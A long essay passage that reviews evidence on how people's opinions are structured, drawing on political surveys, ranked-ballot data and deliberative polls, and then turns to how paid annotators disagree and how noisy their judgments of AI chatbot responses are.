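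Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, replied that the comparison was unfair to the second description. The model allows people on the line to hold different positions along it, but gives everyone in the off-the-line group the same probability of saying yes to a given question. That group can therefore represent only one unusual combination of views. If it captures people who are liberal on economics and conservative on social questions, it fits libertarians, who have the opposite views, very badly. The model then tends to place libertarians on the line, often near the middle, and classify them as moderates. Broockman and Lauderdale produced this error in a simulated survey of 2,500 voters whose opinions varied along two dimensions, and found a similar pattern in most of the real surveys.

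The criticism is convincing and suggests that 72.8% is too high. Even if the figure were correct, it wouldn't conflict with the 14% that Lauderdale and colleagues attribute to ideology, because 72.8% is a share of people and 14% is a share of the variation in answers. The line can be the best of three descriptions of someone and still leave most of their answers unexplained.

### Separate economic and social dimensions

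Many people whose opinions don't fit on a single line might fit in two dimensions. In the surveys from 2016 to 2018, 93% of the people in Fowler and colleagues' study who didn't fit on the line opposed using Medicaid to pay for abortions, about the same as among consistent conservatives (92%). But only 19% of this group opposed raising the minimum wage, compared with 74% of those conservatives. The group shrank when the researchers used two dimensions instead of one, and they suggest that the two may be economic and social policy.

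When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second dimension, the share of variation that ideology explained rose from 14% to 24%, a much bigger relative gain than a second dimension usually brings in Congress. The share due to instability did not change, and about 31% of the variation still came from stable views that neither dimension predicts.

### Why countries look simpler than their citizens

The World Values Survey covers people's views on religion, family, politics and trust in dozens of countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use it to place countries on a well-known two-dimensional map of opinion. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, obedience and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance,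 trust in other people and political participation.

Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported in 2000 that these two dimensions accounted for about 70% of the variation across country averages on ten questions, but only about 40% of the variation across individuals. Two dimensions would account for at least 20% even if the ten answers were unrelated, so the 40% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

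To see how such a gap can arise, suppose four countries of equal size answer several yes-or-no questions. On each question, 80% of people in country A say yes, 60% in B, 40% in C and 20% in D. Within each country, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another.

| Country | Yes to question 1 | Yes to question 2 | Same answer to both | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
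| A | 80% | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

The four country averages lie exactly on a line, so one dimension accounts for all the variation between them. Among individuals, 40% give different answers to any two questions, not far below the 50% expected if the answers were unrelated. With ten such questions, the best single dimension accounts for 28% of the variation across individuals, compared with 10% for unrelated answers. Within any one country, there is no common dimension.

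Averaging the answers of thousands of people within each country cancels their errors, but it also cancels sincere differences between individuals, leaving only the differences between countries. Averaging by party, age group or profession has the same effect. A chart of party averages can therefore show a neat line even when most of the disagreement is between people in the same party.

### What to expect from lay people

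These results suggest that if we ask lay people many separate questions, about public policy or about how a chatbot should handle different requests, their answers on different subjects should correlate only weakly. One dimension should explain perhaps 15% to 25% of the variation, and a second should add noticeably to that. Much of the rest should come from views that people hold consistently but that we couldn't have predicted from their other answers. People who follow the subject closely should be more predictable.

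We should expect more noise on unfamiliar questions. The issues in Broockman's survey were all prominent, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect that on less prominent ones the ideological and idiosyncratic shares would both fall and instability would rise. The answer options also affect the result. Ideology's share rose from 14% to 20% when they reduced the seven options to three, which were moving policy left, leaving it alone or moving it right. People's views on the direction of change followed ideology more closely than their views on how far to go.

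People could still have single-peaked preferences on each question taken separately. Someone might want a chatbot to be very cautious about medication and hardly cautious about politics, and have a single peak on each subject. If everyone were like that, opinions across subjects could be almost unrelated while a median rule still worked for each subject. We can't learn from correlations between questions whether people are like that, because correlations, like roll calls, contain no rankings.

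## How often are people's actual rankings single-peaked?

Few opinion polls ask people to rank three or more options, so most of the direct evidence on single-peaked preferences comes from ballots in ranked elections. Large sets of rankings are almost never exactly single-peaked, so measuring how far they fall short is more informative.

### Exact tests

PrefLib is a public library of preference data that computer scientists use to test voting theory. A 2017 count reportedly found that none of PrefLib's sets of complete rankings was single-peaked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, by Niclas Boehmer and Nathan Schaar, mentions two other tests on human preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues looked at five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association and found no evidence of single-peakedness or similar structures. Mattei used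 Netflix movie ratings to build elections with three or four candidates, and 0.03% of them were single-peaked.

Boehmer and Schaar ran a much broader test, but it has little to do with human disagreement because most of the voters in the 7,582 "elections" they collected are not people. A voter may be one week's ranking of tennis players, one lap of a Formula 1 race, one day's Spotify chart, or one indicator of the quality of life in different cities. To make the elections comparable, they drew 500 samples of 15 candidates and 30 votes from each of 12 datasets. Of the 6,000 samples, 79 (1.3%) were single-peaked.

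All but two of the 79 came from weekly rankings of professional fighters, which hardly change from one week to the next. In a typical sample of these rankings, 89% of the pairs of fighters appear in the same order in all 30 votes. A unanimous profile is always single-peaked, because the shared ranking can serve as the axis, so a nearly unanimous one has a good chance of being single-peaked too. The 1.3% therefore mostly measures how often the votes in this collection were almost identical.

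### One stray ballot

The exact test is also too strict to reveal much about a large electorate. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, describe an election in which many people rank four candidates A, B, C, D and many others rank them D, C, B, A. This profile is single-peaked, but only on the axis A, B, C, D. If one more person votes A, B, D, C, which only swaps the last two candidates in the first ranking, the profile is no longer single-peaked.

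A large electorate would fail a test for perfect single-peakedness even if 99% of its members agreed on an axis and ranked every option accordingly. Suppose each voter has a 1% chance of submitting a ranking that doesn't fit the axis, through carelessness or an unusual taste. A group of 30 voters will then be perfectly single-peaked 74% of the time, a group of 350 only 3% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 elections.

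Researchers therefore measure how much they would have to remove from a profile to make it single-peaked. The voter deletion distance is the smallest number of voters they would have to remove, and the candidate deletion distance is the smallest number of candidates. Erdélyi and colleagues illustrate both with 202 voters and five candidates. A hundred voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and a hundred rank them E, D, C, B, A. Of the other two voters, one ranks them A, B, C, E, D and the other ranks them E, D, C, A, B. Removing these two voters makes the profile single-peaked, so the voter deletion distance is 2 out of 202. Removing any one candidate is not enough, but removing certain pairs, such as A and E, is, so the candidate deletion distance is 2 out of 5.

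This profile is very close to single-peaked when measured by voter deletion, but far from it when measured by candidate deletion. Voter deletion suits an electorate with a few eccentric members, while candidate deletion suits one in which everybody has trouble placing the same candidate, such as the leader of a new party. A third measure, local candidate deletion, can remove a different candidate from each ballot, which makes sense if voters have personal reasons for liking or disliking someone. In the example, removing A from one stray ballot and E from the other makes the profile single-peaked.

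On these measures too, most of Boehmer and Schaar's samples were far from single-peaked. Only about 15% could be made single-peaked by removing at most four of the 15 candidates or 14 of the 30 voters. For half of the samples, removing 22 voters was not enough. In the Spotify data, the result depended heavily on whose rankings were combined. Listeners' tastes within one country change slowly, and when the votes were one country's daily charts over a month, half of the samples became single-peaked after removing at most five candidates. Different countries disagree in many unrelated ways, and when the votes were their charts from the same day, every sample required removing at least nine candidates or at least 21 voters.

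Majority cycles are less likely when rankings are close to single-peaked, but they can still occur. If 499 people rank A over B over C, 499 rank B over C over A, and three rank C over A over B, then 99.7% of the rankings fit the axis A, B, C. The majorities still form a cycle, because A beats B by 502 to 499, B beats C by 998 to 3, and C beats A by 502 to 499. This cycle requires the two large groups to be almost the same size. How often cycles occur in practice has to be measured separately.

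### Two Irish constituencies

In the 2002 Irish general election, voters ranked as many candidates as they liked, and electronic voting machines in three constituencies recorded every ballot. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, used the ballots from two of these constituencies to find the axis that fits the most voters. Their main analysis included only ballots that ranked every candidate, which left 3,800 of 29,989 in Dublin West (nine candidates) and 3,662 of 43,942 in Dublin North (12 candidates).

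On the best axis for each constituency, 109 voters in Dublin West (2.9%) and 14 in Dublin North (0.4%) had single-peaked rankings. The search method guarantees that no other axis fits more voters, even with about 240 million possible axes in Dublin North.

These percentages need to be compared with chance, because a ranking of nine or 12 candidates can fail to fit an axis in many ways. Only 0.07% of all possible rankings of nine candidates fit any given axis. If voters had ranked the candidates at random, the best axis would probably have fitted about a dozen of the 3,800 voters in Dublin West and about four voters in Dublin North. The real figures are several times higher, so the ballots have some structure. Part of that structure may have nothing to do with an axis, since voters who merely agree about which candidates are good and bad will also produce similar rankings.

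Sui and colleagues then relaxed the test, but a single axis still fitted few voters. When they added incomplete ballots, the share fitting the best axis rose to about 6%, as expected, because an unranked candidate can't break the pattern. When they allowed different axes for different groups of voters, covering everyone required at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North, and their own procedure used 447 and 1,452. Even when they removed up to two candidates from each ballot, the procedure needed 31 axes for Dublin West.

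Some features of the data make these results look worse than they would for a typical decision. People who rank a dozen candidates may put little thought into the last few places, and one arbitrary choice near the bottom can keep the whole ranking from being single-peaked. Several parties also ran more than one candidate in the same constituency. A voter may prefer one of a party's candidates to another because that candidate lives nearby or seems more competent, which has nothing to do with their positions on an axis. Both problems would be less serious if people were ranking three or four settings of one policy.

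### What a second axis adds

When Sui and colleagues allowed two axes at once, the fit improved greatly. Each candidate has a position on both axes, as on a map. Suppose a voter's favorite is F. If candidate A is between F and candidate B on both axes, the voter must prefer A to B. If A is between them on only one axis, the voter may rank A and B either way.

The table shows the share of voters who fit the best pair of axes the researchers found, depending on how many candidates could be struck from each ballot.

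| Candidates struck per ballot | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Up to 1 | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Up to 2 | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Up to 3 | 100% | 99.5% |

These might even be underestimates, because the search did not try every pair of axes. Sui and colleagues conclude that two dimensions give an excellent fit, but acknowledge that a looser condition predicts less. This one is so loose that much of the improvement would have appeared with any data.

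Two axes allow every ranking of four options if the options come in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 on one axis and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other, because no option is then between two others on both axes. Elkind and colleagues prove more generally that $d$ dimensions accommodate every possible profile of up to $2^{2^{d-1}}$ options, which is four options for two dimensions and 16 for three.

With nine candidates there are some restrictions, but they can be very mild. For example, four candidates could be in the lower left of the map and five in the upper right, with each group arranged so that candidates higher on one axis are lower on the other. A candidate can then be between two others on both axes only if all three belong to the same group. A voter's ranking fits this map if it is single-peaked within the group containing her favorite, however she ranks the other group. The map fits 22% of all possible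 rankings of nine candidates, while a single axis fits 0.07%. For 12 candidates in two groups of six, the figures are 4.4% and 0.0004%.

The Irish voters' rankings fit two axes more often than these benchmarks, 66% against 22% and 47% against 4.4%, so the second axis probably captures something about how they saw the candidates. But in Dublin West, moving from one axis to two raised the share of real voters who fit from 2.9% to 65.7%, a factor of 23, while the share of random rankings that fit grew by a factor of more than 300. Most of the increase among real voters could come from the weaker requirement.

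Two-dimensional single-peakedness also guarantees less than the one-dimensional kind. It doesn't rule out majority cycles, as Elkind and colleagues note. Generalized median rules still work, according to Sui and colleagues, and the simplest takes the median of people's favorites separately on each axis. But in an election, there may be no candidate at the resulting point. If three candidates are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and each is the favorite of a third of the voters, the median is 2 on both axes, but no candidate is at (2, 2).

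### A left–right order that few voters follow

Even if few people rank all the candidates along an axis, the electorate as a whole might behave as if they did. In *Single-peakedness Based on the Net Preference Matrix*, Spanjaard and Weng tested this using only the margins between pairs of candidates. They call a set of voters' rankings "net single-peaked" if an electorate in which every voter's ranking is single-peaked could have produced the same margins.

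If candidates A, B and C lie in that order on an axis, anyone with single-peaked preferences who prefers A to B must also prefer A to C, and anyone who prefers A to C must also prefer B to C. So in a single-peaked electorate, A's margin over B can't exceed A's margin over C, which can't exceed B's margin over C. Spanjaard and Weng prove that a profile is net single-peaked whenever the margins follow this pattern for every three candidates along some axis. A profile can still be net single-peaked if a few ballots don't fit the axis, because opposite votes cancel out.

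The complete ballots from all 21 wards in Glasgow's 2007 city council election and from the three Irish constituencies gave 24 profiles, and none of them passed the test. In the districts where the computation finished, the largest group of voters whose margins would pass made up 25% to 56% of the total.

Spanjaard and Weng also compared the margins with an ordinary left–right order. They excluded independents, ordered the other candidates by Wikipedia's description of their parties' positions, and scored every possible axis by how often the margins followed the expected pattern. In 20 of the 21 Glasgow wards, at least one order consistent with Wikipedia was among the best 0.3% of all axes. In Dublin North and Dublin West, the Wikipedia orders did no better than a few random orders might have.

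So Glasgow's voters were collectively responding to something like left and right, even though neither their rankings nor the margins were single-peaked. This resembles the finding that averages over many people line up much better than individual opinions do. A recognizable axis, even one with well-known labels, is therefore not good evidence that people's rankings are single-peaked on it.

### People who prefer both extremes to the middle

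Elections may be an unfair test, because candidates differ in many ways at once. But even when the options are different amounts of the same thing, where we might expect single peaks, some people prefer either extreme to the middle. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) discusses the economist Jonathan Aldred's example of someone who likes very short and very long hair but not medium-length hair. The political scientist Patrick Egan has reported survey evidence that some people have such double-peaked preferences about public policy, preferring a strong policy in either direction to the status quo.

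Preferences with more than one peak can be reasonable. Ottonelli and Porello consider three policies on religious schools, ordered by how available they make religious education: banning the schools, allowing private ones, and funding them publicly. Someone might rank public funding first and private schools last because they think a religious education should be open to every family or to none. This ranking has two peaks when the policies are ordered by availability, but only one when they are ordered by equal treatment.

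*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports polls in New Haven, Connecticut, and in Australia that suggest how common double peaks might be. In New Haven, 132 residents ranked three policies for passenger flights at the local airport: ending them, keeping them as they were, and expanding them. The natural axis, with the status quo in the middle, also fitted the most people. Before they discussed the issue, 23% of participants did not fit this axis. Any of them who ranked the policies without ties must have put the status quo last.

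In Australia, 343 people ranked three options: a republic with a directly elected president, a republic with a president chosen by parliament, and keeping the Queen. After a weekend of discussion, the ordering that fit the most people had the parliamentary republic in the middle, and 22% of people did not fit it. Those among the 22% who had no ties in their rankings put the parliamentary republic last. In both polls, the true share of double-peaked rankings is probably lower than these figures, because some participants ranked options as tied, and ties could also count as a failure to fit.

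### Does discussion bring rankings into line?

List and colleagues collected these rankings to test whether discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. They used deliberative polls, which co-author James Fishkin has promoted as a way to learn what the public would think if it were better informed. Organizers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with neutral moderators and question panels of experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the interview questions again.

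The study covers 13 issues from nine such polls. Its measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on one common axis, which is the voter deletion distance seen from the other side. If $m$ of $n$ people fit the best axis,

$$S = \frac{m}{n}.$$

$S$ can't be close to zero when there are few options, because any axis fits a sizable share of the possible rankings. For strict rankings, that share is the minimum value of $S$, which occurs when people's rankings are spread evenly over all the possibilities. The table compares this minimum with the values of $S$ before and after the weekend.

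| Issue | Options | Lowest possible | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity policies (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| New Haven tax revenue sharing | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Texas electricity goals (one poll) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Texas electricity goals (average of two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
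| British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

On average, $S$ rose by 10 percentage points. All of the gain came from issues that had received little or moderate public attention, where $S$ rose by 13 points. On the three prominent issues (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy), it fell by less than a point. List and colleagues expected this, on the theory that people have already discussed prominent issues at home and at work. The British figures don't fit the theory very well, because the monarchy was constantly in the news and yet $S$ was only 65%, no higher than if the rankings had been spread evenly over all the possibilities.

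The largest increase was on whether towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue. The four options ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to a state requirement to share. Of the issues in these polls, this one is most like choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, because its options fall along a single scale. About half of the participants ranked the options in a single-peaked way before the weekend. Afterwards 80% did, including 87% of the better-informed participants.

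The discussions probably caused the increase, based on an experiment within the New Haven poll. Half of the participants discussed the airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In each group, all or most of the increase on revenue sharing came while the group was discussing that topic. Reading the briefing materials at home had little effect.

List and colleagues also tested whether the increase depended on learning. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, they divided participants by how much they knew at the end of the weekend. $S$ rose by 15 points among those who knew more and by 5 points among those who knew less. On the three prominent issues, $S$ rose by 8 points in the better-informed group and fell by 11 points in the other. Among the less informed participants in Australia, it fell from 86% to 68%. The best axis for the group had changed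 over the weekend, and many of these participants still had rankings that fitted the old one.

### What changed when people talked

List and colleagues think that discussion can lead people to see the options in the same way even if they still disagree about which is best. They call this meta-agreement. In their example, people who talk about energy learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still but costs the most. They come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, place the three energy sources along it, and rank them by how close each is to the balance they prefer.

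There are at least two simpler explanations. One is that people who have thought about an issue give fewer careless answers, which rarely fit an axis of four options. If everyone with a real opinion on revenue sharing had been single-peaked from the start and everyone else had ranked the options at random, a fall in the share of random answers from 73% to 30% would have raised $S$ from 52% to 80%. Those numbers are extreme, but the example shows that firmer opinions could produce the increase without any change in how people saw the options. The best axis for revenue sharing was the same before and after the weekend.

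People might also have come to agree about which options were bad. That would make rankings more single-peaked, because an option that most people rank last can go at one end of the axis. List and colleagues reject greater agreement as an explanation for the results because first choices became slightly more dispersed on average. But their index of agreement counts only first choices, so it can't detect growing agreement about last place.

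The axes from Texas are compatible with this explanation. Five of the electricity polls offered the same four policies: renewable energy, conservation, new fossil fuel plants and buying power from elsewhere. In three of the five, the best axis after the weekend had fossil fuels at one end and bought power at the other, with renewables and conservation between them. We would expect this order if fossil fuels and bought power were the least popular options, and they had the fewest first choices in all three polls. It is an odd way to order the policies by their effect on the environment. In the other two polls, the axis ran from renewables and conservation to fossil fuels and bought power, which looks more like a shared view of the issue.

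Ottonelli and Porello object to the explanation on different grounds. They accept that deliberation might produce single-peaked preferences through meta-agreement, but argue that this would take far more agreement than supporters of the explanation admit. People would have to agree on what is at stake, on where each option falls, and on ranking the options only by their distance from each person's favorite.

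Agreeing on what is at stake is harder than it sounds, because people usually defend their preferences by appealing to something good. If a group agrees that only productivity matters, everyone will want the most productive policy. To disagree along a line, people need two values, such as productivity and fairness, and must believe that a more productive policy is always less fair. Suppose instead that the order from most to least productive is X, Y, Z, but the order from most to least fair is Z, X, Y. The ranking of someone who cares only about fairness will then have two peaks on the productivity axis, at X and Z, because Y lies between them and is ranked last.

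People also have to agree on the facts. The energy example works only if everyone believes that wind costs more than gas and gas costs more than coal. Someone who thinks wind is the cheapest faces no trade-off, and may rank coal above gas for reasons unrelated to the environment. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement leaves little room for pluralism and may be harder to achieve than agreement on the best policy.

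Their argument about perfect single-peakedness is convincing, and it makes the persistent exceptions in the polls unsurprising, but it doesn't show that partial agreement is useless. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles of three options and found that a Condorcet winner became more likely as $S$ rose. The polls also show that a weekend of discussion can raise $S$ considerably on an unfamiliar issue, whatever the mechanism.

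But the participants had balanced information, trained moderators and a reason to listen to each other, and discussion without those conditions may have the opposite effect. In computer simulations that Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published in 2021, discussion among people with a strong bias toward their own opinions tended to create cyclic group preferences.

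## What do annotators disagree about, and how much of it is noise?

Much of the evidence on how people disagree over AI responses comes from annotators whom developers pay to compare responses. One or more models write two to four responses to each prompt, and one or more annotators then choose the response they prefer or rate each one separately. When several annotators judge the same responses, developers often train the reward model only on the majority's choice, and some leave out the pairs that annotators disagreed about most. Published datasets may therefore show little of the disagreement among annotators.

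*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses individual annotators' judgments from two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judge each pair, marking one response as significantly or slightly better, or the two as tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators score the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The paper treats a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference, and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

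A pair of responses counted as divergent if annotators disagreed on which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

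The 39% is less informative than it looks, because a single dissenter is enough to make a pair divergent. Suppose four annotators all prefer the same response, but each picks the other one by mistake 12% of the time. If we ignore ties, at least one will dissent on 40% of pairs.

### Length, format, refusals and unclear requests

Zhang and colleagues read samples of divergent pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several causes.

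| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
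| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators who disagree about the second pair may have the same tastes but understand the request differently.

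In MultiPref, different ways of refusing caused disagreement four times as often as the choice between complying and refusing. For example, one response might lecture the user while another apologizes and corrects a false assumption. A single caution setting would miss this difference because it describes only how often a model refuses. The HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements over ways of refusing or over refusal on safety grounds, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmful requests. What annotators disagree about depends on what developers ask them to judge, much as party leaders' choice of bills affects what Congress appears to disagree about.

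The percentages are rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 random divergent pairs from each dataset, so sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way on a share near 40%. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed. Their agreement was moderate, at just under 0.6 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement and 0.62 to 0.68 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap.

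Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their categories don't establish this, because a coder can see that two responses differ in length but not whether that difference caused the disagreement. Chatbot responses often differ in length, so coders would find this "cause" in many pairs even if annotators had chosen at random. We would need to apply the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed, to see how much more common each cause is when they disagree.

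The researchers also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. Given one pair of responses where annotators had significant preferences on both sides and one where they didn't, the best of these models picked the more divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text of the responses. Noise would be partly predictable too, since people presumably choose more randomly between two responses that are about equally good.

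### More annotators, or the same annotators twice

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had 25 annotators judge each of ten pairs of responses per prompt, for a total of 12,500 comparisons. They also collected 18,750 ratings of single responses. Annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and on some pairs their answers were split almost evenly among all the options.

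With only four annotators, it is hard to tell a lopsided split from an even one. If 75% of people prefer one response, four annotators will still split two against two 21% of the time. With 25 annotators, the estimated share is usually within 20 percentage points of the truth. But we can't tell from a 13 to 12 split whether the annotators have firm opinions or are choosing at random.

We can tell noise from real disagreement by asking the same people the same questions again, as Broockman did with political questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes this as a way to monitor annotators, because differences between people can't affect whether one person's two answers match.

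Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair used personal information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
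|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The 68% is close to the 65% that Converse found for political questions in the 1950s, though his interviews were two years apart and these were three days apart. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. Some of the 24 changed answers may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

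If all 24 did switch to the other response, the switches would be consistent with everyone having a fixed preference and misreporting it 20% of the time. Two answers from the same person would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four annotators with identical preferences and this error rate would produce at least one dissenter on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is loose, because MultiPref allows ties and its count leaves out disagreements in which every preference was slight, but it shows that noise could account for a large part of the divergence between annotators.

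Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses on a scale up to 100, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. When the same person rated both versions, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

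Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Converse to argue that many annotations don't express a preference. That seems right for the greeting, which gives people little to have a preference about, but it is less clear for more substantial responses. Someone who sees merit in both responses may choose one of them 75% of the time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can be a weak but real preference.

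Noise doesn't necessarily cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of the gap in ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

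Annotators may also fail to recognize their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they did not notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. But careless reading probably doesn't fully explain unstable preferences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some of the same pairs after a delay and in the opposite order. Their ratings were highly stable. People can evidently read two responses consistently, but may be less consistent when deciding which one they prefer.

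Annotators can differ from each other in stable ways even when their single judgments are noisy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A statistical classifier given a single annotation identified its author 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers averaged 50 annotations by the same person, the classifier was right 96% of the time. Much of what it detected may be writing style rather than judgment, but the result suggests that we need many answers per person to see how people differ.

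### Age, gender, country and politics

Several studies have found differences between social groups in how annotators judge AI responses, but most of the disagreement is within groups, so knowing an annotator's group doesn't tell us much about their answers.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the rating.

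People in the same group still disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within groups (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Overall, raters gave different scores to the same response in 85% of cases, although a one-point difference on the five-point scale was enough to count.

A clear difference between groups can explain very little of the variation between individuals. If 50% of women and 40% of men call a response toxic, a large survey will detect the gap. But in a sample with equal numbers of each, gender accounts for only 1% of the variation in answers.

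In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of all 150 requests that Ghafouri and colleagues later reanalyzed. They chose the requests so that many would be borderline. Demographic and psychological traits, including politics, education, empathy and moral values, explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation is between requests. But even of the variation that request features left unexplained, traits account for only about 3%, or 9% in combination.

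DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, is another test of how much groups matter. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans from different ethnic and age groups to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. A second set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

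Studies of these and similar safety ratings disagree about how much demographics matter. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) calls their role powerful, but found that ethnicity mattered only when combined with other factors, such as gender or how harmful the conversation was. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings, where agreement between raters was 0.24. It found stronger signals in ratings of toxic comments and doctor-patient conversations.

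Results from other annotation tasks are also mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues in which a model given annotators' real demographic groups did no better than one given randomly shuffled groups. But the paper reports that demographic information contributed substantially when its own model used rich combinations of traits instead of single traits.

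However, a model given enough combinations of demographic traits can nearly identify each annotator, and may then learn individual habits rather than group patterns. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies reporting gains from demographics did not compare their models with one given only each annotator's identity. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from groups.

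The DICES data also show a large difference between professionals and lay people. In 30% of the 350 conversations, a trust and safety expert judged the conversation unsafe while most of the raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in only 4%. Random errors alone probably would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The experts apparently had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe, and a single dimension of strictness could describe that kind of disagreement.

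### Ten causes are not ten dimensions

Zhang and colleagues found different kinds of causes for disagreement. Length varies by degree, so people could in principle have a preferred length, but there is no obvious scale for choosing between two comic poems. People may also disagree because they interpret an ambiguous request differently, or because only some of them notice an error in a response. This variety makes it unlikely that one dimension covers all the disagreement, but we can't find the number of dimensions by counting causes.

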